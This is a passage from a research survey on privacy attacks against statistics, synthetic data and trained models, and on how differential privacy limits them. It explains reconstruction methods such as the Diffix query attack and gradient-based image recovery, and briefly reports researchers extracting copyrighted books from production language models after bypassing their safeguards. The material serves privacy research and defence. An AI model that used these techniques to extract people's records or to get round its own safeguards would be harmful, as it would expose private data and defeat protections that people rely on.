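DP is a special case of a slightly modified version of this definition. A coin toss decides which of two adjacent datasets the mechanism gets, and the other is used for comparison. If the mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP, the inequality holds for every adjacent pair and every matching rule, because the attacker's output has nearly the same distribution whichever dataset the mechanism used. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the mechanism is not (ε, δ)-DP, some adjacent pair and some matching rule violate the inequality with δ/2 in place of δ.

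The same reasoning covers one person drawn from a population. If Alice's record is independent of the others, the attacker's output matches it at most e^ε times as often as it matches the record of a stranger from the same population, plus δ. Swanberg and colleagues likewise calculate the baseline for the specific guess the attacker makes. Suppose Alice's image is the Mona Lisa with probability 1/2 and otherwise one of a million equally likely photographs. At ε = 1, a guess of the Mona Lisa has at most a 73% chance of being right, while a guess of a particular photograph has at most a 1.4 in a million chance.

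DP doesn't guarantee the inequality for every matching rule when S and T are entirely separate samples. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, about half of them diabetic, and publishes the number of diabetics with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If a match means being within 5 of a sample's true count, the published number matches S 99% of the time and a fresh T only about 6% of the time. Hardly anybody would call that reconstruction, so whether the definition captures reconstruction depends on the matching rule.

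A mechanism can be Narcissus-resilient without being DP. Cohen and colleagues analyse one that publishes the exact share of people with some attribute unless that share is close to 0 or 1. By their formula, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a hospital with 10,000 patients could publish the exact number of diabetics whenever it lies between 1,308 and 8,692. The guarantee applies to an attacker who tries to name one patient and say whether that patient is diabetic, and it assumes that the patients are independent draws from a population. The hospital has to withhold extreme results because the count for a rare disease can easily be several times the expected number, which raises every patient's risk by the same factor.

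This weaker guarantee has two large gaps. Unlike DP, it doesn't stop an attacker who knows all the other patients' data from subtracting them from the exact count. Narcissus resiliency also doesn't generally survive composition. Suppose each patient has two random nine-digit numbers, and the attacker wants the first. One release contains the second number, and another contains the digit-by-digit sum of the two, without carrying. Neither release alone gives any information about the first number, but anyone with both can subtract to get it exactly.

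### What the attacker knew beforehand

Narcissus resiliency assumes a known population. In *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025) extend it to attackers who are also unsure about the population. They draw the population at random from a range of possibilities and then draw both S and T from it. The insurer's conclusion about smokers would be just as accurate for the smokers in T, so it doesn't count as reconstruction under this definition, even if the insurer learned a lot from it.

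They also argue that a model can contain a lot of information about its training data even if nobody can extract a record from it. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has 40 random secret bits. The hospital splits each patient's bits into 20 consecutive pairs and publishes a row showing whether the two bits in each pair are equal. These rows contain half of the information in the data. They also make membership inference easy, because a patient's record always matches one of the rows, while a stranger's has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching one. Yet each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an attacker who guesses a patient's 40 bits gets only 20 right on average.

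If the attacker has a list of 2,000 records that includes all 1,000 patients, they can pick out every patient while mistakenly including about one other person. Kaplan and colleagues question whether this attacker extracted the records from the release, since the list already contained them. They propose counting a reconstruction only if the attacker's side information left the record sufficiently uncertain. By that standard, choosing the right image from a list of ten would not normally be reconstruction.

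This leads them to dispute what fingerprinting attacks show. These attacks use the published averages of many attributes to decide whether a known person was in the data. Other researchers have used them to prove that some learning tasks require a model to memorise its training data. Kaplan and colleagues reply that this is membership inference, because the attacker must already have the record. Under the same assumptions about the data, they prove that a hospital can publish the exact average of every yes/no attribute, and an attacker who has nothing else will almost never produce a record that agrees with some patient's on at least 96% of the attributes. The averages fix how many patients have each attribute but not which ones. (The proof requires enough patients and attributes.)

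An attacker who knows every other patient's record can again recover the last one by subtraction. To prevent this, the hospital can add enough noise to make each average separately DP with a small constant ε. The total ε then grows with the number of attributes and may be far too large to prevent membership inference. But the amount of unknown detail in a record grows at the same rate, so exact recovery of a whole record remains very unlikely unless the attacker already knew much of it from side information.

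Kaplan and colleagues stress that their definition is not a definition of privacy, since it doesn't stop an attacker from learning sensitive facts. A patient who wants to hide one diagnosis gains little if an attacker can learn it but can't reconstruct the patient's other attributes.

### A test for one model and one dataset

Researchers who attack a model usually have only one model and one training set. They often don't know exactly how the developers trained the model, and they have no distribution from which to draw a second dataset. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a separate test for whether someone has extracted a string from a model.

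Earlier definitions required an efficient program that outputs x when given y. Any string meets that requirement, because the program can contain x and ignore the model. Requiring the program to be shorter than x isn't enough either. If x is "34" repeated 1,000 times, a one-line program can print it without the model.

Cohen and colleagues compare the length of the attack program with the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x with no input. The extraction is convincing if the attack program is much shorter than that. They measure its quality as

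1 − (length of the attack program) / (Kolmogorov complexity of x),

so values close to 1 are the most convincing. The programming language must be a standard one, because somebody could invent a language in which a single command prints x.

Suppose an attacker's program is 200 bytes long. A random nine-digit insurance number contains only about 4 bytes of information, so recovering one number doesn't pass the test, even if it came from the model. If the same program recovers 1,000 such numbers, they contain about 3,700 bytes, and the quality is about 95%.

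For approximate recovery, the relevant complexity is that of the easiest acceptable answer. Suppose an attacker gets two guesses at a string of 1,000 random bits and succeeds if either guess is right on at least half of them. A few lines of code that print random bits will succeed at least three times in four, which proves nothing about the model. The test also needs a rule about repetition. A chatbot that recites the Bible passes easily because the Bible is long and has no short description, but the Bible probably appears in many training examples. An analyst looking for privacy violations can limit the test to strings that appear in only a few examples.

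The main difficulty is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If ordinary compression software can't shrink the recovered text much, that suggests high complexity but doesn't prove it. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If such a string appears in the training data, a short program that contains the seed could print it without the model. Assuming such generators exist, Cohen and colleagues construct cases in which no efficient checker can tell a convincing extraction from a worthless one.

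The test also doesn't account for how the attacker found the program. Cohen and colleagues describe an attack on an image generator in which researchers searched the training data for the captions of unusual images, then gave those captions to the model. The program is tiny compared with the image it recovers, so the extraction is convincing. But Narcissus resiliency doesn't rule out this attack in general, because the researchers used the training data to write the program.

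### Attribute inference and imputation

A diagnosis or an ethnicity is far too short for a test based on complexity, so the alternative is to measure how well somebody could guess it without the model. Statisticians have made such guesses for decades by imputation, which fills in missing values from the other fields in a record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared attribute inference attacks directly with imputation in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*

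Researchers trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knows everything in 10,000 of these records except whether the patient is Hispanic, which about 28% are. Common attacks put each possible answer into the record and look at how the model's prediction or its confidence changes. Three of these attacks were correct for about 58% to 64% of patients, which is worse than the 72% accuracy of answering "not Hispanic" for everybody.

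Jayaraman and Evans then gave the attacker an easier and more worrying goal: to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The attacker has some complete records of other patients from the same population. For imputation, the attacker trains a separate network on those records. Jayaraman and Evans also designed an attack that looks inside the hospital's model, finds the ten neurons whose activity is most closely related to being Hispanic, and combines them with imputation. These are the shares of the 100 named patients who really were Hispanic:

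| Complete records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With the model, trained without DP | With the model, trained with DP (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% | 57% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% | 52% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the model, while one with 50 records roughly doubles their success rate by using it. Training with DP made no clear difference to the attack, although it reduced the model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%. The attack also worked about as well on people outside the training data. With DP and 5,000 records, it was correct for 62% of the patients it named from the training set and 59% of those it named from outside, a gap within the margin of error.

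The attacker's advantage against the DP model therefore depends on the baseline. It is about 3 percentage points over the same attack on outsiders, zero over imputation from 5,000 records and 28 points over imputation from 50. DP limits only the first advantage. The other two measure how much the model reveals about the population to someone who already knows a lot about it (5,000 records) or a little (50).

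People disagree about whether that kind of inference violates anybody's privacy. On one view, which Jayaraman and Evans trace to Frank McSherry, learning about a population is simply science. They accept this where the population's patterns are already public, since releasing the model then adds no risk. But often those patterns aren't public, and the model lets an attacker guess accurately about a particular person, who can be harmed by the guess wherever it came from. They cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argued that this should count as a privacy risk whether or not the person's record was in the data.

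The source does matter for choosing a remedy. Jayaraman and Evans looked for patients whom imputation had marked as probably not Hispanic but whom the model's neurons strongly indicated were Hispanic. About 39 per run were in fact Hispanic, roughly half of all the patients with that combination of signals. They then retrained the model without those 39 patients' records. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, along with 11 patients who had not been exposed before. Patients can't prevent this kind of inference by withholding their own records, so the hospital would have to restrict access to the model or find a way to limit what it reveals about the population.

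## Attacks measured on statistical tables and synthetic data

In 2018, Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim reconstructed real bank records through Diffix, a commercial query system with no DP guarantee. Its maker, Aircloak, had offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Diffix answered unlimited counting queries and added Gaussian noise to each answer. The noise grew with each condition in the query, so an attacker couldn't define a random group by listing its members.

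The attack in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* got around this by multiplying each client's number by a prime, raising the result to a power such as 0.7, and including the client if a chosen digit of the answer was, for example, even. This needed only one condition and produced groups that were random enough for the linear program. The attack tried to learn whether each client's loan had a particular status. For 73 clients, it used 3,500 queries, whose answers had noise of standard deviation 4, and got every status right. It also made no errors on groups of 110, 130 and 142 clients.

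By the accounting for Gaussian noise, 3,500 such counts use a privacy budget of ρ ≈ 109, or ε ≈ 187 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The attack on random groups of hospital patients also got nearly every bit right at about that budget. In Cohen and Nissim's simulations with 100 clients and 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 99% when the standard deviation of the noise reached 5, and below 95% when it reached 7. The number of clients had little effect on accuracy.

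The attacker had to know which client numbers existed, but a similar attack could reveal them. In a simulation with 100 possible numbers, this second attack found 11 of the 12 real ones with no false positives.

Aircloak then restricted the functions that analysts could use in queries, according to *When the signal is in the noise* (2018). A later version of Diffix, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), doesn't let analysts specify who is included in a count. Restrictions like these make it harder to form random groups, but by themselves they don't limit the total privacy loss.

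### The 2010 Census

Cohen and Nissim could choose their own queries, whereas an attacker on the 2010 US Census has only the tables that the Census Bureau published. The Bureau swapped the locations of some households and then published more than 150 billion statistics from the swapped file. Many of these statistics describe single blocks, and some blocks have only one resident.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports the Census Bureau's own attack on these tables. The Bureau used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For populated areas, those 34 sets contain about 5 billion independent counts, or about 16 for each of the 308.7 million people.

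In the smallest blocks, an attacker can reconstruct a person's record just by reading the tables. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists this person as White, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues used software that searches for a set of complete records that matches every published count.

They then compared the reconstructed records with the original census responses. On all five fields, including age in years, 46.6% matched. When age only had to fall into the right one of 38 groups (single years up to 21, then mostly two to five years wide), 91.9% matched. The second figure is approximate recovery in the sense of "each record nearly right", but the tables made it easier to achieve. They already list how many males and females of each age group live in every block, so the software only had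 to work out each person's race and ethnicity.

### Certainty and guesswork

The Bureau's early results claimed that an attacker with accurate outside data could re-identify 179 million people. They met two kinds of criticism. The Bureau had used only one reconstruction, but Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number fit the tables and that each assigns different identities to the respondents.

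Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much any two valid reconstructions can differ. In 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can confirm this from the published tables alone. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records in any valid reconstruction can differ from the swapped file. Adding two sets of tables raised the number of people whose records are certain from 83 million to 97 million.

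This only partly answers Muralidhar. The calculation uses age groups, and exact ages within a group can often be arranged in many ways. The certainty also applies to the swapped file rather than the original responses, although the two agreed for 96.4% of people.

Ruggles and Van Riper raised the other criticism, that an attacker could do as well by guessing. To test this, Abowd and colleagues simulated an attacker who matches a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to the reconstructed records and reads off each person's race and ethnicity. On the national figures, the critics were right. With commercial data from around 2010, the attacker was right about 41.2% of the people matched, while guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block would have been right for 45.9%. With accurate outside data, the figures were 77.9% and 76.6%.

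Abowd and colleagues replied that the national figures include many guesses that would be right even if the person had not answered the census, such as guessing that someone in a 96.7% White county is White. To isolate what comes from a person's own response, they looked only at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common answer in their block, who are the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose block has only one valid reconstruction.

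There are 3.36 million such people. With accurate outside data, the attacker matched 2.42 million of them, and 95.2% of those matches were correct. Guessing the most common answer would have been right for 2.5%, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population would have been right for 20.2%. If one of these people had been missing from the census data, the attacker would have had no record of that person's sex and age group to match.

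Abowd and colleagues used the confidential responses to decide who belonged to this group, so 95.2% isn't exactly how confident an attacker could be in a particular match, but the gap is too large to be the result of guessing.

When several reconstructions fit the statistics, an attacker can still work out which records are more likely to be right. *Research highlights*, Ted's blog post about attacks on statistics, describes a method that Dick, Dwork and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker runs the reconstruction many times and ranks the records by how often they appear. A record that appears in every run is much more likely to be right than one that appears in a tenth of them. The exhaustive attack on noisy counts gave the attacker no way to rank records like this.

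Another method in Ted's post, by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, can establish facts about parts of a dataset with certainty even when the whole can't be determined. It lists possible claims, such as "exactly one person aged 70 lives in this block", and uses integer programming to prove that some of them hold in every dataset that fits the published statistics. This can work when an agency has published relatively few tables.

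Public statistics can reveal facts more damaging than race or age. Ted cites work by Steed, Qing and Wu on how they can reveal which households in subsidised housing exceed the occupancy limits and could therefore face eviction.

### The system for the 2020 Census

For 2020, the Bureau replaced its old method with a DP system. The budget is large. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, give it as ε ≈ 19.61, compared with about 26 for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File. (The figures cover different products.)

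Abowd and colleagues tested what an attacker would get in practice by running the 2010 responses through the 2020 system, with the final settings for that file, and repeating their attack. They also tried swapping 5% and 50% of households. The last column gives the share of correct matches for the group most at risk when the attacker has accurate outside data.

| Protection | Match with exact age | Match with age group | Correct for those most at risk |
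|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2010 method | 46.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% | 46.8% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% | 32.7% | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 DP system | 18.9% | 36.6% | 21.8% |

For the people most at risk, the attack on the DP tables did hardly better than random guessing in proportion to the block's population. When half of all households were swapped, the attacker was still right more than three-quarters of the time.

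The protection depends strongly on block size. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the share of records that matched by age group fell from 74% under the 2010 method to 8% under the DP system. In blocks with at least 1,000 people, it fell only from 92% to 76%. Many residents of a large block share the same sex, age group, race and ethnicity, so records reconstructed from slightly wrong counts still match most of them.

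The DP system produces a set of noisy records and then computes the tables from them. When Abowd and colleagues compared the noisy records with the census responses, 24.6% matched when age had to be exact and 36.7% when only the age group had to match. An attacker who reconstructs records from the DP tables therefore gets close to what the Bureau would reveal by publishing the noisy records. The tables and the noisy records have the same privacy guarantee because the tables are post-processing of the records.

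This test used 2010 responses, so it doesn't measure recovery from the tables the Bureau published for 2020. It also measured only one attack, which the Bureau had designed for exact counts and which didn't model the noise.

### Completing records from a synthetic table

A data holder can also publish a synthetic table, whose made-up records are meant to have the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Golob and colleagues, whose attacks won a NIST competition in 2025, studied how much such a table helps an attacker complete the record of someone in the original data. The attacker uses the table and a few known facts about the person to predict the rest of the record. In the main test, the known facts were age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status.

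They compared fourteen attacks on thirteen generators, their term for methods of producing a table. Two of the generators edit the real records instead of making up new ones. The five datasets cover incomes, the 1940 census in Arizona, housing in California, businesses and diabetes.

Their score weights each correct answer in inverse proportion to how many people share it, so each possible value of an attribute carries the same total weight. An attacker who guesses that nobody has a rare disease therefore scores only 50 out of 100. If an attribute has ten possible values, always guessing the most common one scores 10.

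One of the best attacks is also one of the simplest. The attacker trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the synthetic table to predict a hidden attribute from the known ones, then applies it to the real person. These are its average scores on 10,000 records from Adult, a set of US incomes from 1994, where always naming the commonest value scores about 10:

| Release | Score |
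|---|---|
| Cell suppression, no DP | 52.3 |
| TabDDPM, no DP | 38.9 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 24.1 |
| MST, ε = 100 | 25.1 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 25.4 |

Cell suppression removes the records of people with rare combinations of known attributes and publishes the other records unchanged. TabDDPM is a diffusion model for tables. MST adds noise to counts for single columns and selected pairs of columns, then generates records that fit the noisy counts.

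Results depended far more on the choice of generator than on the attack. The strongest attack overall, CoBP-RA, adjusts the random forest's predictions so that a person's predicted attributes fit together. It averaged 28.2 across the releases, compared with 26.5 for the random forest alone.

The attack's success also depends on how many attributes the attacker already knows, and which ones. Going from three known attributes to six raised the random forest's score by 15.5 points, while going from six to ten added only 2.7. With six known attributes, knowing facts about a person's work and hours gave a score 3.6 points higher than knowing demographic ones. On the diabetes data, demographic facts were more useful.

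### Why recovery levels off

For all six DP generators in the study, recovery rises until ε is about 10 and then changes little. On the Adult data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator and on what the attacker knew. Raising ε from 10 to 1,000 changed the average by between −0.9 and +3.4 points for the five generators in that comparison.

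Golob and colleagues attribute this to what the generators can represent. Suppose half of a hospital's patients smoke, half take a certain drug, and the two are unrelated. A side effect occurs in everyone who does exactly one of these things and in nobody else. Any two of these three columns look unrelated. For example, half of the smokers have the side effect, and so do half of the non-smokers. A generator that measures only pairs of columns would therefore produce a table in which the side effect looks random, even if it added no noise. An attacker who knew whether Alice smokes and whether she takes the drug would guess correctly whether she has the side effect only half the time.

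The exceptions fit this explanation. A generator called AIM measures larger combinations of columns as its privacy budget grows, and one of the three attacks, naive Bayes, kept improving against it, from 20.8 at ε = 10 to 25.0 at ε = 100. Naive Bayes adds up the separate links between each known attribute and the hidden one.

Which generator leaks most also depends on the data. In the Adult data, one column restates a person's education as a number. MST always preserves the link between the two education columns, which accounts for nearly all of its extra leakage compared with PrivateGSD, another of the six generators. In the diabetes data, the useful information is spread over many weak links. MST keeps only a few of them, and it leaks less than AIM and PrivateGSD.

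The levelling off was measured on particular generators, and DP doesn't guarantee it. In the side-effect example, a generator that also counted combinations of three columns could reveal the answer for every patient at a large enough ε. A hospital that relied on the levelling off and then changed its generator could lose that protection even if it kept ε the same.

Golob and colleagues expect that an attacker who also knew which counts MST had measured could do better than the attackers in this study, who saw only the published table. In earlier work, they found that membership inference against MST and PrivateGSD keeps improving as ε rises to 1,000. They haven't tested neural networks trained with DP-SGD or language models that generate tables with DP.

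At ε = 10, these attacks already recover nearly as much as they would at ε = 1,000, so the plateau does not make ε = 10 a cautious choice.

### People who were not in the data

A high score can mean that a generator has memorised individuals or only that it has preserved the patterns of the population. To tell which, Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people whose records the generator had used and on others from the same population whose records it hadn't. The original tables had 1,000 records each. The attacker knew everything about a person except which of two income groups they were in, so always naming the more common group would score 50. This test is a practical version of the comparison in Narcissus resiliency.

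| Release | People in the data | People not in the data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

Rank swapping exchanges values between real records, while Synthpop generates synthetic data one column at a time, without differential privacy. An attacker does equally well against Synthpop and TabDDPM when the targets are people who were not in the training data. But TabDDPM also exposes details of the people it was trained on, even though all the released records are synthetic.

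None of the DP generators had a gap clearly above zero, even at ε = 1,000. The test used five samples, so it could easily miss a small gap. For MST at ε = 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5 to 6.5 points. The average gap could also be near zero even if the generator memorised a few people's records.

Without DP, some people can be at much greater risk than others. On 10,000 Adult records, the random forest attack on TabDDPM scored 3.4 times as high for the 10% of people with the most unusual known attributes as for everyone else. Few synthetic records resemble an unusual person, so those that do are more likely to derive from that person's own record. For MST, which uses DP, the ratio was 1.0 at ε = 1 and 1.3 at ε = 1,000.

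When the diabetes dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records, the random forest's attack score fell from 75.1 to 47.7 against TabDDPM but rose from 58.6 to 87.1 against cell suppression. Cell suppression became more vulnerable because fewer combinations of attributes were rare enough for it to remove.

### How close an attack comes to the limit

Scores like these are hard to compare with the theoretical ceilings, because the ceilings depend on the attacker's prior, and nobody knows the true prior for a real dataset. Swanberg and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own data. They fitted a statistical model to real records from the American Community Survey and from calls to the San Francisco Fire Department, drew 100 new records from it to serve as the private dataset, and used the model as the attacker's prior.

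The released statistics were counts with Gaussian noise added, each for a combination of three columns, such as the number of people who are 40, unemployed and unmarried. The attacker knew some of the columns and first guessed the others from the prior. The attacker then adjusted the guessed values step by step until the counts they produced were as close as possible to the noisy ones, and rounded the result to valid answers.

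At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with every other column of the survey data known, the attack correctly inferred 65% of the entries for sex. Guessing from the prior alone was right for 56%, and the theoretical limit was 84%. By Bayes' rule, a baseline of 56% gives a ceiling of about 78% at ε = 1. The 84% limit is higher because it allows for luck, and the attacker should exceed it at most 5% of the time.

For most of the columns tested, the limit at ε = 1 was at least 80 correct entries out of 100, mainly because the entries were easy to guess from the other columns. A high limit therefore doesn't mean that the noisy counts reveal much.

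Without noise, the same attack recovered the target columns completely. Swanberg and colleagues conclude that attacks that work well on exact counts may be far from the best possible against noisy ones. At ε = 3, the attack also did no better than the prior when it had to recover more than five columns at once.

The attack did better when an answer only had to be close. At ε = 1, it beat the prior for age group and for the postcode of a fire call at every level of tolerance tested. In some cases it reached the theoretical limit, but only a version that makes little allowance for chance.

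## Attacks measured on trained models and the case for larger budgets

Language models trained without DP sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted gigabytes of training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B yielded nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial models from 2025 and extracted 76.8% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing safeguards. After bypassing safeguards, they extracted 95.8% from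 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered no more than 10%.

Attackers have had much less success against models trained with DP, often even when ε was far too large to guarantee anything about membership. This may mean that data holders can safely add less noise and get more accurate models, or that nobody has found the right attack yet.

### Rebuilding an image from a classifier

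In 2022, Balle and colleagues tested their informed attacker, who lacks only one training image, on image classifiers. If the model is as simple as logistic regression and its training added no noise, the attacker can solve equations to recover the missing record exactly. For a neural network, the attacker has to learn from examples instead:

1. Put a substitute image in the missing image's place and train a copy of the model.
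2. Repeat this with many different substitutes.
3. Train a second network that takes a model's parameters and outputs the image that went into that model.
4. Give this second network the parameters of the released model.

When classifiers were trained without DP, the attack produced close copies of handwritten digits and of the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10. It worked nearly as well when the attacker saw only the model's outputs on a few hundred images, not its parameters.

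Balle and colleagues then trained the digit classifiers with DP. Even a large ε stopped the attack, and the models lost almost no accuracy. With more noise, the attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the missing image, because the second network was relying on what it had learned about digits in general.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, gave the attacker more information by including the noisy gradients from every training step. The DP guarantee also covers these gradients, because the accounting for DP-SGD treats each step as a release. At each step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the known images, which leaves the missing image's gradient plus noise. The attacker then searches for an image that would have produced similar gradients.

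At large budgets, this attack's errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the 2022 attack, so the 2022 attack had failed at some budgets partly because it was weak or lacked the gradients. But even the stronger attack began to work well only somewhere between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on digits, and between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

An attacker who has a list of ten images that includes the missing one can succeed at a much smaller ε. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the gradient it would have produced at each step and measures how closely that gradient lines up with the noisy gradient left after the subtraction. If every gradient has length C, the right candidate scores C² per step on average, while an unrelated one scores about zero. The noise in each step's score has a standard deviation of σC². Over T steps, the right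 candidate's lead grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only in proportion to √T.

Hayes and colleagues compared this attack with an upper limit on its success rate, which they calculated directly from the noise in DP-SGD. This limit has the same form as 1 − f(baseline), but they estimated it by simulation. They made the comparison on CIFAR-10, using DP to train only the last layer of a network pretrained on the public ImageNet dataset. Every step used all the training images, and the attack succeeded nearly as often as the limit allowed.

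The table shows the accuracy of these models on new images and the limits on an attacker's success, calculated as 1 − f(baseline) for Gaussian noise at the same budgets. The last column gives the limit for an attacker trying to recover a random nine-digit number in the missing record.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy | Picking the image out of ten, at most | Recovering a nine-digit number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
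| 1 | 61.9% | 16% | 5 in 10⁹ |
| 10 | 89.1% | 76% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 91.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| No DP | 93.9% | – | – |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 adds 27 percentage points of accuracy and still protects the nine-digit number well, but it exposes the image to anyone with a short list of candidates. Raising ε further to 100 adds only two more points and removes both protections.

The attack also stayed fairly close to the limit for lists of up to about 1,000 candidates when ε was below 10. The gap widened with longer lists or larger budgets.

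### The same ε with different risks

Hayes and colleagues also found that two models with the same ε and δ can differ in how easily an attacker can reconstruct their data. They trained digit classifiers for 100 steps with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, varying the probability that an image is included in each batch and adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee the same. At a probability of 99%, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of picking the right image out of ten was about 35%, and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. At 1%, the bound was about 20% and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. Random guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so the attacker's greatest possible advantage over guessing fell from about 25 percentage points to about 10 at the lower probability.

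The same ε can allow different average success rates because (ε, δ) fixes only one point on a mechanism's error curve. With δ = 10⁻⁵, that point depends heavily on very rare events. If each batch contains 1% of the images, a given image takes part in one of the 100 steps on average. In 37% of training runs it takes part in none, so the attacker can only guess. In a few runs it takes part in several steps, and ε has to cover those runs too. But the attacker's average success depends mostly on ordinary runs, which reveal much less. If nearly every batch contains the image, runs don't differ in this way, so the same ε allows a higher average success rate.

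A hospital that compares two training procedures by their ε alone could therefore choose the one that is easier to attack. The later limits from Kulynych and colleagues and from Swanberg and colleagues avoid this problem by using the full curve.

These attacks all use the gradients from every step, but a hospital normally publishes only the finished model. Hayes and colleagues note that the finished model can have a stronger DP guarantee than the full set of gradients, though researchers have proved this only in some special cases.

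### Secrets planted in GPT-2

Swanberg and colleagues tested how much a finished language model reveals. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune GPT-2 (continue training the existing model) on new data that included 100 planted records, each made up of a unique label and a secret. The secret was one of ten new tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) that they had added to the model's vocabulary for that record. The attacker gave the model a label, then combined the probability the model assigned to each of the ten possible secrets with prior knowledge of how common each one was.

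They repeated the test with three priors, scaled down from random nine-digit strings, nine-digit passwords and names in emails. For comparison, they simulated an ideal attacker who observes each secret through Gaussian noise and makes the best possible use of that observation.

For equally likely secrets, the ideal attacker almost exactly matched the theoretical limit. For passwords and names it did worse than the limit allows, so a tighter limit may be possible. The practical attack on GPT-2 came close to the ideal one at ε = 1 and ε = 100, but fell well short at ε = 10, especially for passwords and names. Swanberg and colleagues think this is probably because the practical attacker sees only the final weights. The model may have memorised a secret early in training and then lost it, whereas the ideal attacker benefits from the privacy loss of every step.

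Swanberg and colleagues' maximum budgets for these secrets (17.8 for random strings, 2.37 for names and 0.25 for passwords) come from the theoretical limit, not from these experiments. In the formula, the budget for names corresponds to a baseline of about 0.5% and the budget for passwords to about 18%, as if almost one in five people with a nine-digit password had chosen the most popular one. At ε = 1, a release can close 24% of the gap between the baseline and certainty for the most popular password, but far less than 5% for a typical one. At ε = 10, it can close almost the whole gap for the most popular password and the likeliest name, but hardly any of it for a random string.

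### A language model trained with DP from the start

Fine-tuning with DP protects only the new data, so anything GPT-2 had memorised from its original training text remains available to an attacker. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD throughout. It was the largest openly available language model trained with DP from the beginning when it was released in 2025, according to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025).

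The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a random nine-digit number appears in only one sequence, an attacker's average chance of recovering it is therefore at most about 7.5 in a billion. Each training step sums the gradients of about 518,000 sequences and adds noise to the sum once, with a standard deviation in each coordinate of 0.61 times the clipping length. Using such large batches reduces the noise relative to the sum.

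A sequence can contain several short documents or only part of a long one. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. By the rule for groups, a passage in seven sequences has ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. For 13 or more sequences, the rule gives a δ above 1 and so no guarantee.

To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as exact if every token matched and as approximate if it was within an edit distance of 10%. They detected neither kind in VaultGemma but found memorisation in every version of Gemma trained without DP. Approximate matches matter in this test because they were about 24 times as common as exact ones in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes newer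 models trained without DP.

A random sample consists mostly of text that appears only once, which even ordinary models seldom reproduce. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gives figures for Comma, an open model trained without DP. It correctly continued 0.9% of the passages that appeared once in its training data, and 48.5% of those that appeared ten or more times. (Only 26 of the tested passages were in the second group.)

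Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore tested VaultGemma on repeated text. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. These are the shares of the passages that each model continued correctly on the first attempt:

| Model | All 50 tokens right | Within 10% |
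|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
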